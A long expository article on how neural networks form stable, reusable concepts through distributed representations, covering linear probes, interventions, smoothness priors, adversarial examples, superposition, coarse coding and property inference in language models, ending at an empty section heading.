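# How distributed representations in neural networks give rise to stable, reusable concepts

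## What a concept inside a neural network is

An artificial neural network is a mathematical function with a very large number of adjustable constants, which a training procedure sets from examples. An image classifier is trained on pixels and labels, and a language model on text, but neither has a component reserved in advance for a concept such as "red" or "plural". Yet after training, different instances of the same thing often produce a common pattern in the network's internal numbers, and that pattern can also appear for inputs unlike any in the training data. Researchers in machine learning and neuroscience have been trying to explain this since at least the 1980s.

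### Units, layers and points in space

The basic part of a network is the *unit*, or neuron. A unit multiplies each number it receives by a *weight*, adds the products and a constant, and passes the sum through a simple nonlinear function, commonly one that replaces negative sums with zero. The result is the unit's *activation*. Units are arranged in *layers*. The activations of one layer are the inputs to the next, and the last layer's activations are the network's output.

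Training starts with random weights. The procedure runs examples through the network, measures the errors in the output as a single number, the *loss*, and computes for each weight how the loss would change if that weight increased slightly. It then moves every weight a small step in the direction that lowers the loss and repeats with more examples. This procedure is called *gradient descent*, and no step in it specifies concepts for the network to learn. The *seed* identifies the random starting point, and comparing two runs that differ only in their seed shows whether a result is repeatable.

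A layer's *representation* of an input is the list of activations it produces for that input. A list of two numbers can be plotted as a point on graph paper, and a list of 4,000 numbers is likewise a point in a space of 4,000 dimensions. In a network where each layer feeds only the next, one layer's list determines everything the later layers compute. *Geometry of Distributed Representations* (Bau, 2024) gives this as the reason researchers usually study one layer at a time.

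Suppose a layer has two units, and three inputs produce the points A = (3, 4), B = (6, 8) and C = (4, 3). The distance from A to C is √2, about 1.4, and the distance from A to B is 5, so C is A's nearest neighbour. But A and B lie in the same direction from the origin. *Cosine similarity* measures how closely two vectors agree in direction. It is their *dot product* (the sum of the products of matching entries) divided by the product of their lengths. For A and B it is (18 + 32) / (5 × 10) = 1, the maximum. For A and C it is 24/25 = 0.96, and for two vectors at right angles it is 0. So C is most similar to A by distance, but B is most similar by cosine similarity. Claims about representations often depend on one of these measures, and the measure is often left unstated.

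In a *local* representation, each item has its own unit. In a *distributed* representation, each item is a pattern of activity over many units, and each unit takes part in the patterns for many items.

In *Representation Learning*, Bengio, Courville and Vincent (2012) set out three ideas that have since been used to explain how concepts arise. *Smoothness* is the assumption that nearby inputs should generally produce nearby outputs. *Explanatory factors* are the separate causes, such as shape and colour, that produce the data, and the idea is that what a model learns about one mostly holds whatever the others are doing. A *distributed representation* encodes inputs with shared units, and it can distinguish exponentially many inputs because each unit helps represent inputs that are far apart.

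### Sixteen coloured shapes

Take sixteen simple images: a circle, a square, a triangle and a star, each in red, green, blue and yellow. Olah (2023), in *Distributed Representations*, uses coloured shapes of this kind, borrowed from a 1989 work by Thorpe, to compare ways in which units might encode them. Three of the codes are enough here:

- The *pair code* has sixteen units, one for each coloured shape. A red circle activates the red-circle unit and nothing else.
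- The *colour-and-shape code* has eight units, four for colours and four for shapes. A red circle activates "red" and "circle".
- The *dense code* has four on/off units. They have 2⁴ = 16 possible patterns, one for each image.

All three codes tell the sixteen images apart perfectly. They differ in whether "red" has any place of its own.

### Decoded, represented, used

The claim that a network "has the concept red" may mean that an outside observer can decode redness from its representation, that the representation has a component for redness that stays the same whatever the object's shape, or that the network's later computation uses redness to produce its output. These claims need different evidence, but the literature often conflates them.

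Here, a *concept* is a property or category that a network represents in the same way across many inputs and uses in later computation. *Artificial Neural Nets and the Representation of Human Concepts* (Freiesleben, 2023) proposes a similar definition, in which part of a model represents a concept if it is active for instances of the concept and if removing or manipulating it changes the role the concept plays in the prediction. A concept need not have a human name. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) allows for units of information that recur inside a network and match no human category. A *feature* is any direction or other component that an analysis method picks out, whether or not it corresponds to a concept. Usage varies, and Barez and colleagues reserve the word for structures that affect behaviour.

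The standard tool for decoding is the *linear probe*. It computes a score w·h + b, where h is the representation, w is a list of weights and b is a constant, and a positive score counts as "red". The researcher fits w and b on labelled examples without changing the network.

A probe can detect red in the pair code with a weight of 1 on each of the four red units, 0 on the other twelve, and b set to −0.5. Every red image then scores +0.5 and every other image −0.5, so the probe classifies all sixteen images correctly. But the code has no single unit for red. The vectors for a red circle and a red square are at right angles, and a red circle is exactly as far from a red square as from a blue star. The red images are grouped together only by the probe's weights, which came from the researcher's labels. Olah makes the same point about this code, saying that a probe would find "red" in it but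 that it still should not count as having a red feature.

Barez and colleagues describe one remedy, a *control task*, in which researchers give the inputs random labels, train a second probe on those labels, and subtract its accuracy from the real probe's. The pair code fails this check because a probe can pick out any four of the sixteen images, so the probe for "red" and the control both score 100%. The danger is similar with words because, as *Geometrically Disentangling Concept Learning from the Language Modeling Loss* (2026) points out, a probe can do well by memorising which words carry which label.

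A linear probe can also miss information that is present. The dense code contains all the information about colour, since each image has its own pattern. But random assignment can give the four red images any of 1,820 sets of four patterns, and a linear probe can separate the red images from the rest for only 88 of those sets. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (2026) makes the general point that a linear probe's failure does not show that the information is missing.

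Fitting the probe on some shapes and trying it on others is a better test of whether "red" has its own component. *Abstract representations emerge naturally in neural networks trained to perform multiple tasks* (Johnston and Fusi, 2023) explains this with red and blue berries of different shapes. In the colour-and-shape code, a probe trained only on red and blue circles puts its weight on the "red" and "blue" units, so it works on squares without further training. In the pair code, the same training changes only the weights on the red-circle and blue-circle units, so the probe gives a red square and a blue square the same score.

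In *Learning shapes neural geometry in the primate prefrontal cortex*, Wójcik, Stroud and colleagues (2026) examined a simulated population whose units responded to random mixtures of colour, shape and their combination. Linear decoders could extract all three variables, but a decoder fitted on one set of conditions performed at chance on another. *Decoding Task Progress from VLA Representations* (2026), a study of robot-control models, makes a related distinction. Decodability is "weak" if the probe works on inputs like those used to fit it, and "strong" if the same probe also works, without refitting, after someone changes the relevant parts of the input.

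Being able to decode a property from a network does not show that the network learned it or needs it for its task. In *What shapes feature representations?*, Hermann and Lampinen (2020) made images that varied in shape, texture and colour, much like the sixteen above, and ran them through two standard image networks with random weights. A linear classifier decoded colour perfectly from the last convolutional layer of one of them, AlexNet, where guessing would have been right one time in seven. When they then trained networks on a task that did not depend on a given property, decoding accuracy for that property fell but usually stayed above chance.

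### Testing use by intervention

To find out whether a network uses a property, researchers change the representation partway through the computation and watch the output. The simplest change removes a direction w:

h′ = h − (h·w / ‖w‖²) w

The formula subtracts the part of h that lies along w. The opposite change, called *steering*, adds a multiple of a direction v to h, so that h′ = h + αv. The direction v is often the average representation of inputs with the property minus the average representation of inputs without it.

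Removing "red" from a red circle in the colour-and-shape code sets the red unit to 0 and leaves the circle unit at 1, so a later layer that names the image loses the colour but keeps the shape. In the pair code, the probe's direction runs across all four red units, so removing it subtracts 0.25 from each, leaving the red-circle unit at 0.75 and the other three at −0.25. The probe no longer detects red. A later layer that names the image after its most active unit still outputs "red circle", because it doesn't use red as a separate feature. A later layer that adds up the four red units to determine whether the image is red now gets zero and can no longer identify it as red. The representation and the probe are identical in both cases, so whether the network uses redness depends on the later layers, which the probe does not test.

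The two codes also respond differently to steering. The vector for turning blue into red is the average activation for red images minus the average for blue ones. In the colour-and-shape code, adding this vector to a blue circle produces exactly a red circle. In the pair code, adding it once leaves the blue-circle unit the most active, and adding four times as much activates all four red shapes equally, so the code no longer shows that the shape was a circle.

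Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020), in *Amnesic Probing*, ran the removal test on BERT, a language model that predicts words from their surroundings. They fitted a probe, removed its direction, and repeated this until no linear probe did noticeably better than guessing the most common label. A probe could identify a word's part of speech with 92% accuracy. Removing that information cut word prediction accuracy from 94% to 62%, while removing the same number of random directions, as a control, cut it only to 90%. Probes could also locate the beginnings and ends of phrases, with 85% and 83% accuracy, but removing that information raised word prediction accuracy by a fraction of a point. Across the six properties they tested, probe accuracy did not predict how much the model depended on the property. They suggest that BERT may use phrase boundaries in earlier layers, leaving a trace in the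 last layer that is not used afterwards.

A probe can also rely on the wrong parts of a representation that the network does use. In *Decodability is Not Causality*, Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026) studied a probe for truth in Google's language model Gemma-2-9B while the model answered "True" or "False" under instructions to deceive. They split the representation into features with a sparse autoencoder, a small network that rewrites a representation as a sum of a few learned directions. Removing features that mattered to both the probe and the model's answer flipped 13% to 27% of answers, depending on how many were removed. Removing equally large sets that mattered only to the probe flipped 6%, and removing random sets flipped 1%. When they chose the features on one half of the data and tested on the other, removing the shared features flipped 12% of answers, against 8.5% for the probe-only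 features, so the difference is real but perhaps smaller than in the first test.

Interventions also have limits. An unchanged output does not prove that the network ignores a property, because, as Barez and colleagues note, a redundant copy elsewhere may do the same job. Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise*, argue that a changed output supports only a narrow claim. If editing a layer makes a model refuse requests, this shows that editing there changes refusal under the tested conditions, but not that the researcher has found the only mechanism of refusal or that the edit will work on new kinds of prompt.

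### Kinds of stability and reuse

*Stability* means that a concept's representation persists under some change, so a claim of stability is vague unless it specifies the change. *Reuse* means that the same representation works in combinations, languages or tasks other than those in which the network learned it. The examples below use "red" to show how the kinds of stability and reuse differ.

| Kind | What changes | What would show that it is absent |
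|---|---|---|
| Stability under small input changes | A few pixels, or the position of the shape | The "red" score flips although the image still looks red |
| Stability under retraining | Only the seed | After the best alignment of the two runs, no direction in the second marks the red images |
| Stability across networks | The design, size or training data | The same comparison fails between two networks that both name colours correctly |
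| Stability across contexts | The surroundings of the shape | A probe fitted on plain backgrounds fails on the same shapes in a crowded scene |
| Reuse in new combinations | Training leaves out red stars | The network handles red circles and blue stars but fails on red stars |
| Reuse across languages | English text becomes French | A direction fitted on sentences with "red" is unrelated to sentences with "rouge" |
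| Reuse across tasks | Naming colours becomes sorting by colour | The trained network needs as many examples as one that starts from random weights |

The tests for retraining and for different networks need the alignment step because the order of units is arbitrary. Unit 7 in one run may do the job of unit 12 in another, so comparing activations unit by unit would make almost every concept look unstable. Barez and colleagues report that even within a single run, a probe fitted at one point in training performs worse at another. If "red" fails the context test but a fresh probe finds it in the crowded scene, the information is still there and its direction has moved. If no probe can find it, the information may be gone, or it may be in a form that a linear probe misses.

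Success on one row of the table does not guarantee success on the others. Freiesleben takes transfer learning, in which engineers adapt a trained network to a new task with little extra data, as evidence that networks learn general and reliable concepts. He also discusses a well-known image classifier that labelled a panda a gibbon after researchers added noise too faint for a person to see. Conversely, the pair code could be the same in every training run and unaffected by faint noise, but what a later layer had learned about red from circles would not help it with a red star.

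## Smoothness: similar inputs get similar representations

Bengio and colleagues compiled a list of ten general assumptions about the world for representation learning. The first, which they call the most basic, is smoothness. It means that x ≈ y generally implies f(x) ≈ f(y), where f is the function the network should learn. Such an assumption is called a *prior* because it favours some functions over others before any data arrive.

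One measure of smoothness is the *Lipschitz constant*, the smallest number L for which ‖f(x) − f(y)‖ ≤ L‖x − y‖ for every pair of inputs. If L is 2, moving the input by 0.1 can move the output by at most 0.2. A layer's weights limit how far it can stretch distances, and replacing negative sums with zero never stretches them, so a network of three layers that each at most double distances has L ≤ 8. Engineers can therefore encourage smoothness by penalising large weights, a technique called *weight decay*. *Recent Advances in Autoencoder-Based Representation Learning* (Tschannen, Bachem and Lucic, 2018) gives weight decay as an example of how most practical systems already use the smoothness prior.

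### Generalising from neighbours

The simplest method that relies on smoothness alone is *nearest neighbour*: store the labelled examples, find the one closest to a new input, and copy its label. A *Gaussian kernel machine* is a more gradual version, which adds up contributions from all the examples and gives the close ones far more weight:

f(x) = b + Σᵢ αᵢ exp(−‖x − xᵢ‖² / σ²)

Here the xᵢ are training examples, training sets the constants αᵢ and b, and σ controls how far each example's influence reaches. Suppose σ = 1 and b = 0, with a positive example at 0 (α = 1) and a negative one at 4 (α = −1). At x = 1, the positive example contributes 0.37 and the negative one −0.0001, so the output is positive. At x = 10, both contributions are smaller than 10⁻¹⁵ in magnitude, so the examples have almost no effect on the output.

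This is *local generalisation*, where the output at x depends mostly on training examples close to x. It works if the examples are dense relative to how quickly the target changes. Bengio, Delalleau and Le Roux, in *The Curse of Highly Variable Functions for Local Kernel Machines*, showed that if the target changes sign 2k times along some straight line, a Gaussian kernel machine needs at least k training examples to reproduce it. A target that changes sign a million times along a line therefore needs at least half a million examples, even if the pattern is perfectly regular and can be described in one short sentence.

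### Counting combinations

The number of examples needed can grow exponentially with the number of factors, a problem known as the *curse of dimensionality*. If twenty independent two-valued factors produce the data, they have 2²⁰ = 1,048,576 combinations. We can write each combination as a string of twenty bits and define the distance between two strings as the number of bits that differ.

A neighbour-based learner does much worse on some targets than on others. Suppose it has 1,000 random examples, fewer than one in a thousand of the combinations. The nearest example typically differs from a new input in about three of the twenty factors. If the target is a single factor, such as whether an object is red, that factor is among those that differ about 15% of the time, so nearest neighbour is right about 85% of the time. It does worse when the target is *parity*, which is whether the number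 of factors that are "on" is even, because changing any factor changes the answer. An input's twenty closest neighbours all have the opposite label, so nearest neighbour would get the input wrong even if it had stored every other combination. With the same 1,000 examples, it is wrong about 56% of the time, which is worse than guessing.

Bengio, Delalleau and Le Roux proved that solving parity for d bits requires at least 2^(d−1) Gaussians if they all have the same width and are centered on data points. For twenty bits, that is 524,288. The proof shows that an even string and an odd string cannot both lack a Gaussian, so either every even string or every odd string must have its own.

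Parity is an extreme case, since few natural categories flip whenever any one factor changes. According to the same paper, 21 Gaussians are enough if they can be placed anywhere in the space. So parity takes many examples to learn here because the learner builds the function out of pieces attached to individual examples, not because parity is intrinsically complicated. A learner with a different prior, such as a preference for functions that a short computer program can compute, could learn parity from far fewer examples.

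### Nearness in pixels and in a later layer

So far, "near" has meant near in the raw input, which is often a poor guide to what things are. Shifting an image of black and white stripes, each one pixel wide, by one pixel flips every pixel. The two images are then as far apart as possible, yet they show the same stripes. Two photographs of the same cat can be far apart in pixels for similar reasons.

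A later layer can bring similar inputs closer together. Tschannen and colleagues show a network that compresses each image of a handwritten digit from 784 pixels to two numbers, then rebuilds the image from those numbers. Different styles of the same digit end up close together in the two-number code, and a digit's position within its group depends on how far it is rotated.

We can write the network as f(x) = g(h(x)), where h is the representation and g is the remaining layers. If g is smooth, inputs with similar representations get similar outputs, even if their pixels differ greatly. Bengio and colleagues recommend using smoothness this way, by applying smooth methods such as kernel machines to learned features, which amounts to learning the measure of similarity from data. But the smoothness of g does not determine which inputs h should place together. If smoothness were the only goal,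 the best h would give every input the same representation.

Some training methods penalize a representation for changing when the input changes. *Deep Learning of Representations* (Bengio, 2013) describes one such method, the *contractive autoencoder*, a network that must also rebuild its input from its representation. Ignoring a difference between inputs lowers the penalty, but the network then can't rebuild that difference. The representation therefore learns to respond mainly to the ways training examples differ.

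### Manifolds, clusters and slow change

The contractive autoencoder works because real inputs occupy very little of the space of possible inputs. The *manifold* prior is the general assumption that data concentrate near regions, called manifolds, with far fewer dimensions than the space around them. Each image in CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs in ten classes, consists of 3,072 numbers. *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment* (Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli, 2026) estimates that the photographs in a single class vary along only about 10 to 20 dimensions. On this view, two inputs are near each other if a short step along the manifold connects them. A series of such steps, as when a cat slowly turns its head, can connect two images that are far apart in pixels.

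*Natural clustering* is the further assumption that different categories lie on separate manifolds with little data between them. For example, the pixel-by-pixel average of a cat photo and a truck photo is a double exposure, which hardly ever occurs among real photographs. A category is then everything that small steps can reach without crossing a gap. Some methods link each example to its nearest neighbours and spread a few known labels along the links, so one labelled cat could be enough to label thousands of others. But Bengio, Delalleau and Le Roux proved that such a method cannot produce more separate regions than it has labelled examples. If every combination of factors formed its own cluster, the method would still need at least one labelled example per combination.

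The third prior, *slow change*, is that inputs close together in time should have similar representations. In a film of a cat crossing a room, most pixels may change within a second while the category stays the same. A training method can penalise changes in the representation between consecutive frames, so that views of the cat get similar representations even when they have little in common as images. Bengio and colleagues trace the idea to work by Becker and Hinton in 1992. As with contraction, a constant representation would reduce the penalty to zero, so the method needs a second goal that preserves information.

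### The preference for low-frequency functions

Trained networks tend to learn smooth functions, even without an explicit penalty on rough ones. Early evidence comes from *On the Spectral Bias of Neural Networks*, in which Rahaman, Baratin and colleagues (2018) trained a network to reproduce a sum of ten sine waves. The network fitted the low-frequency waves, which rise and fall less often over a given stretch of input, before the high-frequency ones. This happened even when the highest-frequency wave was ten times as tall as the lowest-frequency one. They also trained a network to separate two kinds of handwritten digit after adding high-frequency noise to the target values. Its error on clean digits fell at first, then rose as it began to fit the noise.

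Cao, Fang and colleagues (2019), in *Towards Understanding the Spectral Bias of Deep Learning*, gave a mathematical explanation for very wide networks. It uses the *neural tangent kernel*, which measures how much a training step on one input changes the output for another. The kernel splits the target into components, and each component's eigenvalue, λ, sets how fast the network learns it. In the simplest version, a component's remaining error shrinks as e^(−λt), where t is training time. At t = 5, a component with λ = 1 has 0.7% of its error left, and one with λ = 0.01 has 95%. For inputs spread evenly over a sphere, the slowly varying components have the larger eigenvalues, so the network learns them faster.

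Researchers have recently extended the question to transformers, the design behind current language models. Text consists of discrete symbols, so they count *sensitivity*, the number of single-symbol changes that would alter the output. Parity on twenty bits has a sensitivity of 20 for every input. *Can Transformers Really Do It All?* (2026) lists several studies in which transformers favoured low-sensitivity functions. *Understanding the Parameter Space Geometry of Transformers Encoding Boolean Functions* (2026) proves that, if inputs are long enough, a transformer with random weights will almost certainly have some input whose output no single-symbol change can alter. This predicts that transformers should be practically unable to learn to report the first symbol of a string, since changing that symbol always changes the answer. But in the paper's experiments, trained transformers learned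 this task at practical lengths, so the proof is only a loose guide to what transformers can learn.

*Do We Always Need the Simplicity Bias?* (2025) finds that the preference also depends on the nonlinear function inside each unit, and that it does not help on every task. *Position* (2026) raises the more basic doubt that networks may simply learn whatever patterns are most common in the data, and that natural data may happen to be rich in slow variation. The sine-wave experiment counts against this as a full explanation, because the slow waves had no advantage in its data. The two explanations are much harder to separate for natural images and text.

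### Adversarial examples

Networks tend to learn slowly varying functions first and to vary slowly on typical inputs, but their outputs can still change sharply when the input moves in a few particular directions. Take a score that adds up 3,072 pixel values, each with a weight of +1 or −1. If every pixel changes by a small amount ε with a random sign, the changes mostly cancel and the score moves by about 55ε. An attacker who can compute the weights' effect will instead give each change the same sign as its weight, which moves the score by 3,072ε.

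An *adversarial example* is an input with a small change of this kind, chosen to make the network give a wrong answer. Salvatore and colleagues report that an ordinary CIFAR-10 classifier correctly labelled 94.78% of test images, but none when an attack could change each colour value by up to 8/255, about 3% of its range.

The main defence is *adversarial training*, which alters training images to fool the network and teaches it to give the original label anyway. This directly enforces smoothness around each example and makes the network more robust, but it lowers accuracy on unaltered images. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) reports that the most robust CIFAR-10 model on a public leaderboard with entries up to 2024 scores 75.28% under attack and 93.6% on unaltered images. The best ordinary model scores 99.5% on unaltered images. Across 186 robust models, the average loss compared with ordinary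 networks of the same or a similar design was between 3.5 and 17.5 percentage points, depending on the dataset and type of attack.

Researchers still disagree about why the failure is so persistent. Salvatore and colleagues propose a geometric explanation. They started from random noise, adjusted it until a network assigned it to a chosen class with over 90% confidence, and repeated this many times. For an ordinary network, the resulting images varied along about 3,060 of the 3,072 dimensions. The region of images assigned to the class is then so large that it passes close to every possible image, so a small change is enough to enter it. Across 18 networks, the more robust ones had smaller regions, though even the most robust still had about 250 dimensions, compared with 10 for real photographs by the same measure. The measurement is partly circular, because if noise needs only a slight adjustment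 to be classified as a cat, the resulting "cats" will be almost as varied as the noise they came from.

Another explanation is *superposition*, in which a network stores more features than it has dimensions by giving them directions that overlap slightly. Reading one feature also picks up a little of the others. Ordinary inputs activate few features at once, so this interference normally stays small. But if fifty other features each overlap with the one being read by 0.1, and an attack raises each of them by 0.2, the reading rises by 50 × 0.1 × 0.2 = 1, as much as if the feature itself had switched on.

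Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition*, tested this on an artificial classification task. When the network had as many dimensions as classes, it learned directions at right angles, and none of 1,000 attacks succeeded. In image classifiers, the overlaps between class directions predicted an attack's side effects on other classes well when the last layer had two dimensions for ten classes (correlation 0.89), but poorly when it had ten (0.16). They conclude that superposition is enough to cause the weakness but is not its only cause. Gorton and Lewis (2025), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, found that training small artificial models to resist attacks reduced the overlap. Their evidence from a real image network is indirect, since no one can yet measure superposition there. If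 this account is even partly right, sharing dimensions among many features makes a network less smooth.

A network that resists adversarial attacks may still draw the boundaries between categories in the wrong places. In *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization*, Reznik, Sipper and colleagues (2026) generated 1,008 images on which two robust classifiers confidently disagreed, and asked 60 people to choose between the two answers. Each classifier matched people's choices about half the time. The two rates had to average 50%, because every choice matched exactly one classifier. A fairer test used 17 other robust models that had no role in making the images. These models agreed with people 67.3% of the time, while people agreed with each other 81.3% of the time. Adversarial training keeps a network's answer constant within a small distance of each training image,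 but it doesn't determine where one category should end and the next begin.

### Inputs that are far apart

Smoothness can explain why a network that recognises a photograph of a cherry still recognises it after slight blurring, provided nobody chose the change to fool the network. Clustering and slow change can extend the category to cherries in other positions and lighting. None of these explains why a network should represent the redness of a cherry and a fire engine in the same way. Photographs of the two are far apart in pixels, belong to different clusters, and are not connected by a gradual series of real photographs. If a later layer placed them close together along one direction, smoothness would let the network apply what it had learned about red cherries to red fire engines, but it would not explain how that direction arose. To form such a direction, the network needs components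 that very different inputs share. These components also let a distributed code cover exponentially many combinations without an example of each.

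## Distributed codes: many concepts share the same units

In *Distributed Representations*, Hinton, McClelland and Rumelhart (1986) give the example of someone who learns that chimpanzees like onions and will probably then think it more likely that gorillas like them too. A network with one unit per animal doesn't generalize this way by itself, because the new fact changes the weights leaving the chimpanzee unit, and the gorilla unit has its own weights. The designer has to add another process, such as letting activity spread between the units for similar animals.

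In a distributed code, a pattern of activity over many units represents a chimpanzee, and learning a new fact about chimpanzees changes the outgoing weights of every active unit in that pattern. If the pattern for a gorilla shares many of those units, its effects on the rest of the network change too.

### Type and instance

Suppose the network then learns that gibbons and orangutans dislike onions. The estimate for gorillas should fall, because liking onions now looks peculiar to chimpanzees. Hinton and colleagues point out that this correction requires the patterns for all apes to have an identical part, as well as being similar overall. The identical part represents what they call the *type*. The rest of the pattern represents the *instance*, which is whatever distinguishes a chimpanzee, for example, from other apes.

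Suppose each ape activates three units shared by all apes and three of its own, and a readout adds up the weights from the active units to give a score for liking onions. All weights start at 0. Teaching the network that chimpanzees score 1 raises the six active weights equally, to 1/6 each. The gorilla shares three of those units, so its score rises to 0.5. If gradient descent then fits chimpanzees at 1 and both gibbons and orangutans at 0, the shared units' total falls to 0.25 and the chimpanzee's own units contribute the other 0.75. The gorilla's score falls to 0.25, still above its initial 0. If gibbons and orangutans had also scored 1, the shared total and the gorilla's score would have risen to 0.75. A whale that uses none of these units scores 0 in every case.

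Any subset of units can define a type. Apes may share one subset and pets an overlapping one, so a pet chimpanzee belongs to both types. Types can also nest. Mammals share fewer units than apes do, because members of a more general type have fewer features in common.

The same mechanism can cause errors, called *interference*, when a change to one fact spreads to an unrelated one. A designer can prevent interference by giving all items patterns at right angles to each other, but that also stops useful changes from spreading from chimpanzees to gorillas.

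### Concepts as stable patterns

In many of the networks that Hinton and colleagues had in mind, units influence one another until their activity stops changing. A concept in such a network is a stable pattern of activity. Each connection works as a weak rule of inference, such as "if this feature is present, that one probably is too", and a stable pattern violates fewer of these rules than similar patterns do. Part of a pattern is then enough to recover the whole. A description such as "an actor, intelligent, a politician" activates some of the units, and the connections fill in the others, even if one item in the description is wrong.

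This kind of stability protects against gaps and errors in the pattern itself. But the stored patterns can together stabilize another pattern that the network never encountered, and the network then cannot distinguish a memory from a plausible reconstruction.

On this view, a distributed code can represent a new concept without a new unit. A local code needs a spare unit with suitable connections, which may not exist. If a million units each connect at random to ten thousand others, the chance that at least one of them connects to all six of a given set is about one in a million. In a distributed code, small changes to many weights can make a new pattern stable, and further changes can gradually split it into two variants. A concept can therefore emerge gradually, whereas a local code requires a decision at some moment to create it. But Hinton and colleagues admit that choosing the new pattern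 is hard. A random pattern would need large weight changes to have the right effects, and those changes would damage existing knowledge.

They also describe a simulation in which a network learned to link 20 three-letter words to randomly chosen "meanings" through 20 intermediate units, each involved in many words. After long training, it was right 99.9% of the time. Removing one intermediate unit usually caused a few more errors on several words, whereas a local code would have lost one word completely. In 10,000 tests with a unit missing, the network made 140 errors, and in 83 of them it produced the exact meaning of another word.

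In a second test, they added noise to every connection of the intermediate units, which cut accuracy to 64.3%, and then retrained the network on only some of the words. Its performance on the omitted words also improved substantially. The meanings were random, so the retrained words contained no information about the omitted ones. Performance on them improved because all the words used the same weights, and retraining removed the noise from those weights.

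Most current image classifiers and language models compute each output in a single pass through their layers, so their concepts are not stable patterns in this strict sense. The argument about shared weights still applies to them because it does not require the network to settle.

### Coarse coding

Sharing units can also make a code more precise. Suppose a network must use on/off units to represent the position of a dot on a square. A local code divides the square into zones that don't overlap and gives each zone its own unit. With 100 units in a 10 × 10 grid, a dot that moves straight across the square produces 10 different codes. A *coarse code* uses larger zones that overlap. Each position then activates several units, and their combination shows where the dot is.

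Hinton and colleagues measure accuracy by the number of different codes a point produces as it moves a standard distance. The code changes whenever the point crosses the boundary of a unit's zone. If the zones are circles of radius r with centres scattered at random, the point enters every zone whose centre lies within r of its path, and crosses that zone's boundary twice. With 100 zones of radius 0.1 on a square with sides of length 1, about 20 centres lie in the strip 0.2 wide around the point's path, so the point produces about 40 codes as it crosses the square. Doubling the radius doubles the width of the strip and gives about 80 codes from the same 100 units.

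In a space of k dimensions, the strip becomes a cylinder of radius r around the path. Its length stays the same, but its cross-section has k − 1 dimensions, so its volume is proportional to r^(k−1). For n zones, the accuracy a therefore obeys

a ∝ n · r^(k−1)

In two dimensions this is n · r, as with the dot. An edge that ends at a point in three-dimensional space takes six numbers to describe, so doubling the radius multiplies accuracy by 2⁵ = 32. In a local code, accuracy grows only with the kth root of n, so a million units in six dimensions give ten zones along each dimension.

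The formula cannot hold for ever larger zones, since a zone as big as the whole space gives no information about where a dot is. Crowding usually causes problems at smaller sizes, because when several dots fall within the same zones at once, many different arrangements activate the same units. As a rule of thumb, a zone should be about as wide as the typical gap between features that appear together.

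Another limit applies when a later unit adds up the effects of the active units. Neighbouring points activate nearly the same units, so they will have similar effects on the later unit. Coarse coding therefore helps only if the effect a point should have is roughly the average of the effects its neighbours should have. This is the smoothness assumption again, applied to the space of features.

The idea also applies to things that have no position in a space. Each unit then stands for a set of items, and the active units together identify the one item that belongs to all their sets. Hinton and colleagues say that a set is good if membership in it implies something about membership in the others, because a connection can then store the implication. For example, "older people" is a good set if most people marry someone about their own age. Such sets are difficult to find without a designer who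 already knows them.

### A network that learned its own code

In *Learning Distributed Representations of Concepts*, Hinton (1986) showed that gradient descent can find useful sets of features from examples. He drew two family trees with identical structure, one English and one Italian, each containing twelve people. With twelve relationships, such as "father" and "aunt", the trees yield 104 facts of the form "Colin has-aunt Jennifer". Given the first person and the relationship, the network had to output everyone who completed the fact.

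The input used a local code, with one unit for each of the 24 people and each of the 12 relationships, so the inputs for any two people were equally similar. The network therefore could not generalize by assuming that similar inputs have similar outputs. Each of the two input groups fed its own layer of six units, too few to give each person a unit. Two further layers, of 12 and 6 units, led to 24 output units, one per person.

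Hinton trained the network on 100 of the facts for 1,500 sweeps and tested it on the other four. He did this twice, starting from different random weights. One network completed all four facts correctly, and the second completed three. Simple association would have done badly on these questions, because the person named in each had appeared in training only with other answers.

The weights into the six units for people showed what the units had learned to encode. One unit mainly separated the English from the Italians, and most of the others ignored that difference, so an English person and the matching Italian had very similar activity patterns. Another unit encoded generation, with intermediate activity for the middle generation, and a third encoded the branch of the family. *Learning representations by back-propagating errors* (Rumelhart, Hinton and Williams, 1986) emphasises that none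 of these features was explicit in the inputs or outputs. On all four test questions, the network also slightly activated the matching person in the other family, as one would expect if both families used the same weights.

None of the six units encoded the person's sex, even though the network learned relationships such as aunt and uncle. Hinton's explanation is that each of the twelve relationship words already determines the sex of the answer, and one of the six relationship units did encode the answer's sex. The first person's sex would have been useful if the list had included "spouse". The network formed units for distinctions that helped with its task, which need not be the ones a person would mention first.

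Seven of the eight test answers were right, but eight answers are weak evidence. The displayed weights come from a single network, so they do not show whether retraining would produce the same units.

### New facts in language models

In *Latent Taxonomies*, Sobotka, Goliakova and colleagues (2026) looked for the onion effect in language models trained to predict the next word. They invented eight creatures and arranged them in a tree of categories, with two shared properties at each branching point. All the names and properties were made-up words, so the models could not already know them. The researchers mixed sentences about the creatures into the ordinary training text of two model families, Pythia and OLMo 2. They also taught the models a new property for only one creature and measured how likely the models were to extend it to that creature's closest relative.

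The models extended a creature's property to its relative much more readily than they extended the properties of creatures from other categories. When the researchers removed the shared properties from the training text, the difference disappeared. This fits the 1986 account, in which new knowledge spreads through what the patterns have in common. The trained representations fit it too, since creatures with a closer common category had more similar patterns. In OLMo 2 with one billion parameters, a clustering method recovered the entire category tree from these patterns.

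But the effect was weaker in larger models given the same data. Sobotka and colleagues suggest that a larger model can memorise each fact quickly, which reduces the pressure to represent creatures through their categories. Consistent with this, larger Pythia models memorised faster and generalised along the tree more slowly. The effect also faded once the sentences about the creatures stopped appearing in training. Sharing therefore depends on how much pressure the data and the size of the network put on the code, and having many units does not guarantee it.

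Rodriguez, Mueller and Misra (2024), in *Characterizing the Role of Similarity in the Property Inferences of Language Models*, tested whether language models extend properties by category or by similarity. They gave four models questions such as whether corgis are "daxable", given that dogs are. The models separated members of a category from non-members with 79% to 90% accuracy, where chance is 50%. They were also more likely to answer yes when the two things were more similar, with a correlation of 0.59 to 0.68 when similarity was measured from human judgements of the objects. People likewise extend a property of birds to robins more readily than to penguins, even though they agree that both are birds.

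Interventions on the models' representations supported the same conclusion. The directions responsible for the answers reflected both category and similarity, and Rodriguez and colleagues could not separate the two. If all birds shared an identical type part, a fact about birds would extend to every bird equally. Because similarity also matters, a clean division into a type part and an instance part is an idealisation.

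### Counting the regions

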